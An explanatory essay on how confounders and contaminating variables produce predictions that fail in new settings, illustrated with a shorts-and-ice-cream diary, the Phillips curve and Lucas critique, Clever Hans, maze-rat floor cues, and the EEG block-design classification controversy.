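# Confounders in experimental data and why predictions built on them fail in new settings

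## How a hidden variable makes a prediction that fails in a new setting

A confounder is a variable that influences two others, making them correlated even when neither affects the other. Hot weather, for instance, raises both ice cream sales and violent crime. Ice cream sales can therefore be used to predict crime better than chance, but closing ice cream shops would not reduce crime. Doctors, economists, psychologists and builders of machine-learning systems all face this problem when they use patterns in past data to predict what will happen somewhere else or after someone intervenes. A pattern that comes from a confounder can support accurate predictions for years where the data was collected and then fail in another hospital, laboratory or country.

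Two variables are associated when knowing the value of one changes the probability of the other. An associational model predicts an outcome from whatever is associated with it in the data, without accounting for causes. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people without gum disease own more bookshelves than people with it. The result recurs every year in large, representative samples, so it is not due to chance. The association arises because people with more money and education tend to own more books and see a dentist more often, not because bookshelves protect the gums.

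Data alone do not show what causes what. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, discuss a Canadian study in which teenagers who texted heavily tended to be "shallow". Journalists took this as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow. But shallowness might lead teenagers to text more, or some third factor might cause both. This is why *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) treats confounding as a causal concept. Calling something a confounder means claiming that it influences both the predictor and the outcome.

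Some variables cause the same problem without being confounders in that sense. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image-recognition programs that identify cows on pasture but miss cows on a beach. Grass appears in most photographs labeled "cow", though it doesn't make an animal a cow. The label is the answer the program has to predict. A contaminating variable is any variable that is associated with the label or treatment in the data but isn't part of what a study is meant to measure. Confounders are one kind. A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on a contaminating variable and works only while that variable stays linked to the label.

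Unlike a confounder, an effect modifier changes the size or direction of an effect without creating the association. In an example from the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, an exposure triples the rate of a disease in men and raises it by half in women. The exposure causes harm in both groups, but applying the men's figure to women would overstate the effect.

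A "setting" is the place, time, population, apparatus and procedure of data collection (the technical terms are "environment" and "domain"). A distribution shift is a difference in probabilities between the setting where a model was trained and the setting where people use it.

### Shorts and ice cream

Suppose a man records each day whether he wore shorts and whether he ate ice cream, but not the weather. Sunshine makes both more likely. He wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and he eats ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of other days. Wearing shorts has no effect on whether he eats ice cream, so on a sunny day he is just as likely to eat it if he wears trousers.

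A causal diagram of this has points for sun, shorts and ice cream. Arrows run from sun to shorts and from sun to ice cream, but no arrow joins shorts and ice cream.

In a hypothetical diary covering 1,000 days, half of them sunny, a man records whether he wears shorts or trousers and whether he eats ice cream. He wears shorts on 400 sunny days and 50 dull ones, and eats ice cream on 245 of those 450 days (54%). He wears trousers on the other 550 days, 100 of them sunny, and eats ice cream on 105 of them (19%). A reader of the diary would find that he is nearly three times as likely to eat ice cream on days when he wears shorts.

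In general, write x for the predictor (what he wears), y for the outcome (whether he eats ice cream) and u for the confounder (the weather). Then

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

The left side is the probability of the outcome among cases where we happen to observe x. On the right, P(y | x, u) is the probability of the outcome for a given choice of clothes in given weather, here 0.6 in sun and 0.1 otherwise. P(u | x) is the probability of that weather on days when he wears those clothes. Σᵤ adds up the product of the two over every kind of weather. On days with shorts, the chance of sun is 400/450, or 0.89, so the sum is 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.54. On days with trousers, the chance of sun is 0.18, and the sum is 0.19. The whole gap comes from P(u | x), which differs between the two because his clothes are evidence about the weather.

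Now suppose that a friend flips a coin each morning to decide what he wears. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer decide it. The notation for it is do(X = x), or do(x) for short. In the diagram, the intervention deletes the arrow from sun to shorts. As Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show, two things survive the deletion. The weather is as sunny as before, and the outcome responds to clothes and weather as before. But his clothes have stopped being evidence about the weather, so the plain frequency P(u) takes the place of P(u | x):

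P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

With half the days sunny, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 for both shorts and trousers. The association disappears, as it should, because shorts never had any effect.

The coin is an example of randomisation, which means deciding treatment or order by chance so that neither depends on any other variable, known or unknown. Observational data are data that someone recorded without deciding who or what received which treatment. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, as Bashir and colleagues put it, but a small trial can still have more sunny days in one group by chance.

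Without a coin flip to assign treatment, a researcher can still use the formula for P(y | do(x)) on observational data if u accounts for all the confounding and has been recorded. This correction can reverse a conclusion, as in Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's example of 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it; among women, 73% and 69% did, so the drug helped both sexes. In the pooled figures, though, 78% recovered with the drug and 83% without it, because women recovered less often whether or not they took it, and most of the people who took it were women. Weighting each sex by its share of all 700 patients changes these figures to 83% with the drug and 78% without.

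This repair does not work if nobody recorded the confounder. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* that one cannot in general recover P(y | do(x)) from such data without further assumptions. The man's diary has this gap because he did not record the weather.

### Three ways the association breaks

Suppose the man moves to a cloudier town, where a tenth of the days are sunny, and keeps all his habits. He now eats ice cream on 0.34 of his days in shorts and 0.11 of his days in trousers. A forecast from the old diary would still give 0.54 and 0.19, because it doesn't account for the hidden variable, sunny weather, becoming rarer. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) calls this kind of change "latent shift". The frequency of the hidden confounder differs between settings, but everything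 that depends on it responds as before. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. Severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If a hospital starts to receive more of them, the association between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as it did before.

The same move would not harm the predictions of a forecaster who had recorded whether each day was sunny. There is still ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and only the number of sunny days differs. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, meaning that the predictor's frequencies change while its relation to the outcome stays the same. Whether a change in the weather ruins a forecast therefore depends on which variables the forecaster recorded.

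A change in the link between the hidden variable and the predictor can do more damage. Suppose the man moves instead to a place with fierce sun, where he covers his legs on bright days and wears shorts on 10% of sunny days and 80% of dull ones. Half the days are sunny, as at home. He now eats ice cream on only 16% of his days in shorts and 51% of his days in trousers, so the association has reversed. Yet he still wears shorts on 45% of days and eats ice cream on 35%, exactly as before, so checking each column of the diary separately would not reveal the change. Yu and colleagues study this case for programs that judge whether a text is favourable. If most of the Amazon reviews in the training data are positive, a program may treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of praise, and it will make mistakes when Amazon reviews turn mostly negative. In their analysis, a change in P(u | x) alone is enough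 to make the old predictor fail.

The association also breaks when someone intervenes on the predictor. An ice cream seller who read the diary and handed out free shorts would expect 0.54 but get 0.35, the same as without the shorts. An intervention is an extreme case of a changed link because it removes all the hidden variable's influence on the predictor. The person using the prediction causes this change, so the forecast may have been correct every day until someone acted on it.

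The table adds the score of a crude yes-or-no rule, "he eats ice cream if he wears shorts, and otherwise not".

| Situation | Ice cream on days with shorts | Ice cream on days without | Days on which the rule is right | Days on which "never" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, half the days sunny | 0.54 | 0.19 | 69% | 65% |
| Cloudy town, a tenth of the days sunny | 0.34 | 0.11 | 79% | 85% |
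| Fierce sun, shorts mostly on dull days | 0.16 | 0.51 | 34% | 65% |
| At home, a coin decides the shorts | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% | 65% |

The rule scores higher in the cloudy town than it did at home, even though it now does worse than always answering "no". A higher score in a new setting is therefore poor evidence that the association still holds.

Even a perfect experiment's results can change in a new setting. Choosing shorts or trousers by coin flip would give 0.15 for both in the cloudy town, compared with 0.35 for both at home. Barboza and colleagues make the general point that the outcome of an intervention depends on how common u is, even though the effect at each value of u stays the same. The difference between shorts and trousers is zero in both towns because shorts have no effect in any weather. When the confounder is also an effect modifier, that difference changes too. For example,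 a drug that works best in mild cases will have a smaller average effect in a hospital that treats mostly severe ones.

### Why a held-out test misses it

Researchers usually check a predictive model with a held-out test. They shuffle the data from a single collection, train the model on one part and score it on the rest. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training examples, but shuffling also ensures that the confounder is related to the label in the same way in both parts. If the man's friend fits the rule to 700 days of the diary and tests it on the other 300, it will be right about 69% of the time, and nothing in that result will show that its accuracy drops to 34% under a stronger sun.

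Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had sorted the pictures by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned.

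Ordinary training selects whichever rule has the smallest average error on the examples, a principle called empirical risk minimisation. That rule is often a shortcut rather than the one the researchers had in mind. Collecting more data from the same setting doesn't help. A million days of diary entries would only give the 0.54 to more decimal places, and some researchers worry that the same problem affects AI systems that learn from ever larger stores of recorded text.

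An external test, on data from a setting not used in training, can expose a shortcut only if the contaminating variable behaves differently there. The shorts rule would pass a test in any other town with the same weather and customs. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that external validation therefore removes only the features that vary across the populations tested. It proposes looking for a population where there are independent reasons to expect the correlation to break. For the diary, that might be a school whose uniform includes shorts all year round. Finding such a place requires a guess about what the hidden variable is, which the test score does not provide.

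### What a confounded prediction is still good for

The shorts rule is still useful in its original town. It beats "never" by four percentage points, and a seller deciding how much ice cream to stock can count people in shorts each morning as long as the town's weather and habits stay the same. Similarly, Bashir and colleagues mention that yellow fingertips may help a dentist predict gum disease because they are a sign of smoking. Cleaning the fingers would not prevent the disease, but a dentist who only wants to decide whom to examine first does not need to know its cause. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states that explanations and interventions require identifying causes, but prediction does not always.

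Throwing out every variable that is not a cause can also make predictions less accurate. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, simulated an outcome with two causes, one of them hidden, and a third variable that reflected the hidden cause without affecting the outcome. Including the third variable made predictions more accurate while it tracked the hidden cause, but less accurate once the researchers had disturbed it strongly enough. A forecaster usually cannot tell from the old data which of these conditions will hold.

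### The Phillips curve and Lucas's critique

Economists argued about this in the 1970s, over a curve with a good forecasting record. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change*, compared unemployment in the United Kingdom with the yearly change in money wages from 1861 to 1913. Wages rose quickly when unemployment was low, and rose slowly or fell when it was high. Phillips fitted the curve y + 0.900 = 9.638 x^(−1.394), where x is the percentage unemployed and y the percentage change in wage rates, and then tested it on later decades. Unemployment averaged 10.94% between 1925 and 1929. At that level the curve gives a fall in wages of 0.56% a year, and the actual fall was 0.60%. With a seven-month lag, 1950 and the years from 1953 to 1957 also lay almost exactly on the curve. The main exceptions were years when import prices rose fast or wages were deliberately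 restrained.

That is a much harder test than one on held-out data, and Phillips still called the conclusions tentative. Others were bolder and converted wages into prices by assuming that firms add a markup. Humphrey (1986) recounts that the result came to be treated as a stable menu from which a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, granted that the large economic models of the day made good short-term forecasts, and denied that this was evidence about what a new policy would do. Lucas's example concerns sellers who see the price in their own market but cannot tell at once whether it has risen because people want their goods or because all prices are rising. They produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected. In simplified form,

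output − normal output = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

where k is a positive number. Suppose that inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. Output will then be high in years of 4% inflation and low in years of none, and an economist with the records will find a steady trade-off. If the government now holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, the bracket returns to zero and output goes back to normal. The number k is not safe either, since it shrinks as the general price level becomes more erratic and sellers learn to read less into a price rise.

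The hidden variable here is expected inflation, which works differently from the sun in the diary. In this model, inflation does raise output, as long as people don't expect it. But a policy of inflation also changes what people expect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive their formula by assuming that an intervention has no such side effects, and they add that any side effects must be modeled explicitly. Lucas complained that the forecasting models left them out.

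The evidence is mixed on how far a given relation shifts when policy changes. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the break-up of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the US central bank's change of policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, though the relation between interest rates of different maturities did change. Lucas was right that a relation that has forecast well may fail under a new policy, but not every relation breaks down as soon as policy changes.

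The online essay *Gears vs Behavior* draws a general distinction from the episode, between models of what a system does and models of what is inside it. Its example is a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Contestants receive hundreds of thousands of measurements, with 30% held back as test data, and their best program predicts the wheel from the crank very accurately. Then somebody attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand could, or throws a switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears. The program now has no basis for a prediction, but a person who had seen the gears could work out the answer. According to the essay, a model without gears can still predict very well if there is plenty of data and nothing like this changes. Gears are also hard to identify from outside, because a box with three gears and a box with five can turn the wheel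 identically, and measurements of the crank and wheel can't distinguish them.

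## Animal experiments: Clever Hans and the maze rats

In 1904, a horse called Hans was answering questions in a Berlin courtyard, mostly by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed able to add, work with fractions, read, tell the date and name musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a number chart, rewarding him with bread and carrots. The difficulty was that a horse could tap out the same answers by watching its questioner as by doing arithmetic.

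Many people suspected a trick, but von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered other people when his owner was away. In September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, came to look for signals. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, and nobody saw anything. Their report ruled out both tricks and any familiar kind of unintentional sign.

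That autumn, Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions under which a signal could reach the horse and counted the correct answers under each. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the tests.

### Questioners who did not know the answer

Pfungst first showed Hans numbered cards, held so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner had seen the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. In one run, his owner, von Osten, asked him about an 8 that von Osten had not seen, and Hans tapped 14. After von Osten looked at the card, Hans tapped 8.

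Hans also did poorly in the other subjects when the questioner did not know the answer. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew both numbers. When asked to find a written word among several placards, he was right in all 14 trials where the questioner knew its position and in none of the 12 where the questioner did not.

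Researchers now call this precaution blinding. They withhold information from anyone who could use it, knowingly or not, to influence the result. Blinding works even when researchers don't know what the signal is. Hans might have been seeing, hearing or smelling something, but the people near him couldn't give away an answer they didn't know.

A test of Hans has to keep the answer from everyone near him, not only the questioner. In 14 calendar trials he named the right weekday four times, and his keeper, who was standing there, happened to know the weekdays for those four dates. The keeper did not know the weekdays for more remote dates, and Hans could not name them either.

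### Blinders and distance

Von Osten thought Hans had extraordinary hearing and could pick up a question spoken only in the mind, and his experiments seemed to support this. In 20 trials he blocked the supposed sound, for instance with ear-muffs, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials he let it reach the ear, and every answer was right. But von Osten knew which result to expect in each trial. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers with his ears covered, and did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question, even silently. Whatever helped Hans therefore had to reach him later, while he was tapping.

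To test whether Hans relied on seeing the questioner, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand beside him, either in or out of view. Hans strained to see around the blinders, so Pfungst separately counted the trials in which he could not be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner.

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | 35 | 6% |
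| Uncertain | 11 | 18% |
| Yes | 56 | 89% |

Hans wore the blinders in all three groups, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

An earlier test with smaller blinders had given much less clear results. In 39 of 108 trials, it was uncertain whether Hans could see, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans answered correctly more than half the time without seeing anyone, so sight seemed unnecessary. A control that only partly removes a cue can therefore make the cue seem irrelevant.

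Distance mattered too. In 70 trials, Hans responded accurately to a questioner up to three and a half metres away. Between four and four and a half metres only a third of his answers were right, and beyond that none were. Von Osten did most of the asking, under the impression that the experimenters were testing the horse's hearing. (Popular accounts sometimes run the tests together. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 6% as the score when von Osten did not know the answer, but that figure comes from the blinders.)

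### The movement of the head

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number the questioner expected, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head moved a fifth of a millimetre at most, although the wide brim of his hat enlarged the movement by about half.

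Some people objected that the man might be moving because the horse had stopped. Pfungst had two observers with stopwatches time the man's head and the horse's hoof separately. For himself and for Schillings, a zoologist who often worked with Hans, the head moved first in at least 74% of the measurements in every series. The timings were mixed for von Osten, whose movements were the hardest to see.

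Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. Hans would even start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. When Pfungst leaned further forward halfway through a count, Hans tapped faster in 31 of 34 trials, which explained why he had seemed to hurry through large numbers. These were interventions, like the coin that chose the man's shorts, and they showed that Hans followed the cue whatever the question was.

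The head movement lies on the causal path between question and answer. The question makes the questioner expect a number, the expectation causes the head movement, and the horse stops when it sees the movement. Because the movement does not influence the question, it is not strictly a confounder, but it is a contaminating variable in a test of arithmetic. Stopping when the head goes up is a shortcut that gives the right answer to any problem, provided that somebody in view knows the answer.

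### Why an honest questioner did not notice

Pfungst had received right answers from Hans before he knew of any signal. He later described a tension in his head and neck that grew as the taps approached the expected number and then suddenly released. He had to count along and want the horse to reach the number; just thinking of a large number was not enough.

In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse. Twenty-five people each stood beside him and thought of a number while he tapped with his hand, stopping when he saw a signal. All but two made the same involuntary head movement, usually of a millimetre or less, and none of them worked out what he was looking for. He also recorded some subjects' head movements with levers that wrote on a revolving drum and could register a tenth of a millimetre. Two of these subjects knew what he was measuring, which spoiled their signals, and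 the share of numbers he read correctly from one of them fell from 73% to 20%.

Even the horse's mistakes came from the questioner. In one series Schillings was concentrating well, and Hans answered 87% of 31 questions correctly; every error was one tap too few, because Schillings had relaxed too soon. In another series Schillings was nervous and distracted, and Hans got only 40% of 40 questions right and gave one tap too many on another 40%. Schillings also believed for a long time that Hans knew no French. One day he tried "dis deux" and got two taps. Hans kept answering correctly up to *soixante*, but failed at *soixante-six*, when Schillings began to have doubts.

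During the lessons the pins, the balls and the spoken words kept changing, and only von Osten's movement at the last tap regularly came before a carrot. Pfungst concluded that von Osten had trained the horse by accident while trying to educate him. Von Osten might have discovered this if he had asked for something he had not taught, such as the cube root of 729, because Hans would have tapped 9 at once as long as von Osten expected him to. He never asked such a question because he was methodical and did not start a new topic until Hans had mastered the old one.

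Believers had some evidence. Grabow, a member of the school board, reported many successes with questioners who did not know the answer, but he did not describe the conditions well enough for Pfungst to analyse them. There were also seven recorded cases in which Hans was right and the questioner wrong. Count zu Castell, for example, thought it was the seventh of September when it was the eighth, and Hans tapped 8. Pfungst attributed most of these cases to a head movement that came a tap or two late, and admitted that the records of three were too thin to explain. Those three cases are a weakness in his explanation, but a small one compared with the evidence from the blind trials.

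### Rats and the sound of the floor

Psychologists studying how rats learn mazes had a related problem, because a rat that knows its way may be relying on something in the room. Carr (1917) tested this by changing the surroundings while the rats were learning a maze or after they had mastered it. Walter Hunter later built a precisely machined maze and washed it every day, and his animals still learned it without sight or whiskers. He suspected that a steady noise from one side of the room was guiding them, so he built another maze with the choices stacked vertically, all at the same horizontal distance from any such noise.

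At the University of Michigan, John F. Shepard's rats learned courses of up to 29 units in one of his mazes, which was suspiciously good. He concluded that they were finding their way by the sound of their feet, which differed from one part of the floor to another. In 1929 he reported, in about a page, that the rats became confused when he laid rubber flooring or exchanged sections of the floor. Rubber changes the sounds, while exchanging sections moves them to the wrong places and misleads a rat that relies on them. Shepard added that earlier maze results were impossible to interpret unless the experimenters had dealt with the floor. He never published most of this work, which Gwern's online essay *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* has pieced together.

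His student Quin Curtis took this further in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (1936), using a maze made of identical units whose junctions all looked the same. The rat had to turn left at each junction except the last. A rat that couldn't tell the junctions apart could only get the last turn right by somehow keeping track of how many it had passed.

In a 1931 master's thesis, Curtis had already tested rats in a five-unit maze where they had to turn left at the first two junctions and right at the third. The rats did substantially worse when Curtis covered the building's concrete floor with 1.5 inches of sand. According to Gwern, a suspended mesh floor helped the rats least in Curtis's experiments.

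### Feynman's "Mr Young"

Many people know a version of this work from the physicist Richard Feynman, who described it to graduating students at Caltech in 1974. In Feynman's story, a man named Young ran an experiment in 1937 using a long corridor with doors along both sides. Young wanted rats to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they went to the door where the food had been the time before. He painted the doors to match, used chemicals to change the smell, and covered the corridor so that the rats could not see the room, but they could still tell which door had held the food. He finally realised that they were using the sound of the floor, and he set the corridor in sand. The rats then had to learn to go to the third door. Feynman complained that later researchers never cited Young and kept running rat experiments in the old way.

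For years nobody could find the experiment. The obvious candidate was Paul Thomas Young, a well-known animal psychologist, but he had held a doctorate since 1918, and a search of his most likely publications found no mention of sand. In 2023 Frederic Bush, a reader of Gwern's website, found Curtis's work, which a 1935 textbook from Michigan also describes.

The Michigan experiments match Feynman's story well on the sand, the sound of the floor and the third choice, and closely on the date. Feynman could have heard of them at Cornell, where he taught from 1945 to 1950 and Curtis had done postdoctoral work, or at Michigan, where he lectured in the late 1940s. But Curtis used a maze of alleys, while Feynman describes a corridor of doors, and sand made Curtis's rats perform worse, while Young's went on to learn the task. Nothing explains the name Young, and no one has found a document in which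 Feynman gives his source. Gwern says only that Young was "probably" Curtis, and suggests that Feynman confused him with the famous Young or with some minor figure. It seems likely that the story goes back to the Michigan experiments, and it is a reasonable guess that Feynman had Curtis in mind.

Feynman's complaint that psychologists neglected this work is also partly wrong. Shepard was a perfectionist, and his department put little pressure on anyone to publish. He did not finish a full account of the floor cues until 1959, when a journal editor rejected it because the main point had long been known. Psychologists could hardly build on results that Shepard had kept to himself, but if the problem was as well known as the editor said, they had little excuse for so rarely controlling for it.

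### Removing one cue at a time

As Feynman tells it, Young removed one suspected cue after another and watched for the rats to fail. If they fail when a cue is removed, they were relying on it, unless the change upset them in some other way. If they still succeed, they may not use that cue, or they may have another that works as well. Suppose a rat can find the food by either smell or sound. It will still succeed when only one is removed, so an experimenter who restores each cue before testing the next will wrongly rule out both. The experimenter therefore has to keep the earlier cues removed while testing later ones. Feynman adds that if Young relaxed any one of his conditions, the rats could tell again. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five cues can be present or absent in 32 ways.

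The method also tests only the cues that somebody has thought of. Hunter thought of smell, touch and noise from the room, and Shepard called his paper *An Unexpected Cue in Maze Learning*. Geirhos and colleagues relay a later example from a laboratory at Oxford, where rats seemed to distinguish subtly different colours of maze wall. The rats were smelling the paint, and could no longer tell the walls apart once the researchers controlled for odour. Removing known cues cannot show that there are no others, which is one reason some researchers would rather measure many variables than control a few.

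Some tests can rule out cues without listing them first. Pfungst used cards that the questioner could not see, which cut off every signal from the questioner before Pfungst knew what the signal was. In the third-door task, moving the starting point means that no property of any particular door marks it as the right one. Rats that return to the old door show that they can recognise it, and the experimenter can then investigate how. In both tests, the experimenter still has to guess the source of the cues, the questioner in one case and the place in the other, but not which sense the animal uses to detect them.

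### When the controls remove the learning

As experimenters controlled mazes more strictly, it became less clear that rats could still learn them. In a 1948 review that Gwern quotes, Solomon listed several researchers, Curtis among them, who had found that rats could not learn a maze once experimenters controlled every difference the rats could use, inside and outside it. Others, including Hunter and Shepard himself, had evidence that rats could learn from the feel of their own movements alone. Solomon called the results conflicting.

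One can object that such controls defeat their own purpose. Animals use sights, smells and sounds to learn their way around, so a maze without any of them may be impossible to learn. A rat's failure there is little evidence of how it learns anywhere else.

The objection is a good one against anyone who treats the bare maze as the only proper test of learning, but whether a cue is a nuisance depends on the claim being tested. Rats use the sound of the floor to learn their way around a building, so there is no reason to remove it when testing whether they can do that. If the claim is that they can count junctions or navigate by muscle sense alone, a rat's failure on sand is evidence against it. The same applies to Hans. Blinding removed his arithmetic completely, but Pfungst found that he could perceive small movements far better than most people can, a real ability that nobody had been looking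 for.

A control can also work without removing the cue. When Shepard exchanged sections of the maze floor, the rats could still hear differences in the floor, but the sounds no longer matched particular places. Other researchers avoided mazes. Marvin Minsky, who spent time in B. F. Skinner's laboratory at Harvard as a student in the late 1940s, recalled that Skinner put animals in sealed boxes that kept out light and sound, and got reliably reproducible results. Floor cues also matter less for some questions. If a study compares two groups of rats in the same maze, both groups have the same floor, so the comparison can still be valid unless the treatment affects their hearing or their use of sound. Gwern points out that floor cues are not a problem in swimming tests, which are now a major use of mazes.

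## Reading pictures from brain recordings: the order of the trials

Hans picked up cues from people, and the rats picked them up from the floor. A computer program can similarly pick up cues from recorded data. In one influential experiment on reading the brain, the cue was the time of each recording.

Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from about half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. The network was right about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Earlier studies had typically tried to distinguish only two kinds of object. The team had posted a version of the work under the same title in 2016, which ended with a plan to find out which brain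 areas and frequencies carried the information.

### One block for each class

Six people each looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes, while 128 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The classes included German shepherds, pizzas and grand pianos. Each photograph stayed on the screen for half a second, and all 50 photographs in a class appeared one after another in a 25-second block. The screen then went blank for ten seconds before the next class. Each person therefore saw each class in only one block. The experiment took about 23 minutes, in four sessions with rests in between.

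Researchers call this a block design. It is common in brain research because people respond more consistently when similar pictures are shown together. But EEG signals drift over seconds and minutes for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as slow voltage changes in the skin. Suppose the voltage at one electrode rises slowly during a session, and the pizzas come third. A voltage typical of the second minute will then be associated with pizzas, although it would have been the same if the person had been looking at canoes. With 128 electrodes drifting in different ways, the combination of voltages can indicate the time within the session quite precisely.

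Spampinato and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the photographs, used 10% to choose between versions, and tested it on the remaining 10%. Each photograph was in only one group, but every block had photographs in all three. A test photograph of a pizza was usually shown within a second of a training photograph of a pizza. The network could therefore label it correctly by matching the voltages to a moment in the session, and testing on photographs from the same blocks could not reveal this.

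Elapsed time is a confounder here because the recording drifts over time and the experimenter's timetable determines when each class of photograph is shown. Randomizing the order of the photographs removes the link between time and class.

### Testing the 83%

In *Training on the test set?* (2018), Li, Johansen and colleagues at Purdue University reanalysed the experiment's published data and made new recordings of one person. They later extended the work to six people in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*.

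The researchers first ran the released program on the released data, and it got about 93% right, somewhat better than the published figure. They then cut each trial down to a single millisecond, chosen at random from the time the photograph was on the screen, and the network still scored 92.9%. The brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to recognise an object, so a network that relied on this process should do much worse with one random instant of it. The result shows that the network didn't need to follow a response as it unfolded, but it could still have been detecting a steady brain state that comes from looking at one kind of object for 25 seconds. The researchers needed new recordings to test that possibility.

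They showed the same 2,000 photographs with the same timing, once in blocks by class and once in random order. With the blocks, they reproduced the high accuracy of the 2017 study. In random order, every program they tried scored at chance. The same people, laboratory and equipment produced both results, so nothing peculiar to the original laboratory can explain the high scores. They found the same pattern with short film clips of human actions. Defenders of the 2017 study later objected that people respond more weakly to a jumble of pictures than to 50 dogs in a row.

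A fairer test of a block design uses test trials from blocks that were not used in training. The 2017 data had only one block per class for each person, so the only way to do this was to train on five people and test on the sixth. Accuracy fell to chance. But brains and skulls differ between people, so a network might fail on a new person even if it had learned a real brain response to pictures of pizza.

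Li and colleagues could avoid that problem with one of their own participants, who had completed the blocks three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. They trained a classifier on one run and tested it on another. When the order was the same, accuracy dropped steeply but stayed above chance if they kept the slow parts of the signal. When the order differed, accuracy was at chance. Changing the order served the same purpose as Shepard's exchange of floor sections in the rat maze. A second recording session is therefore not a sufficient safeguard if the classes come in the same order again.

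The researchers also reproduced the high accuracy with labels unrelated to what the pictures showed. The random-order recordings also had pauses, which divided them into 40 blocks, each with a mixture of classes. The researchers replaced the true labels with one arbitrary label for all the trials in each block. The programs scored far above chance, and almost perfectly when the slow parts of the signal were present. Since each block contained a mixture of objects such as dogs, pianos and pizzas, no response to a class of object could have produced this result. Time alone was enough to produce high accuracy in these recordings, but the test doesn't show how much of the 2017 score came from time.

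Another test addressed that question more directly. The 2017 paper described a filter that kept only frequencies between 14 and 71 hertz (cycles per second), which would have removed most of the drift. Its authors told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and that they had not applied the filter. When the critics filtered out everything below 14 hertz and reran the original program, accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. With a cut-off at 5 hertz, it was 29.7%. Most of the score therefore depended on slow components of the signal. An accuracy of 32.4% is still 13 times chance, but it isn't clear evidence of recognition, because the test trials still came from the same blocks as the training trials. The filter removes slow voltages but not slow changes in the strength of fast ones. If a person's jaw gradually tenses, for example, the fast activity from the muscle grows stronger,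 so its strength still indicates when a trial was recorded.

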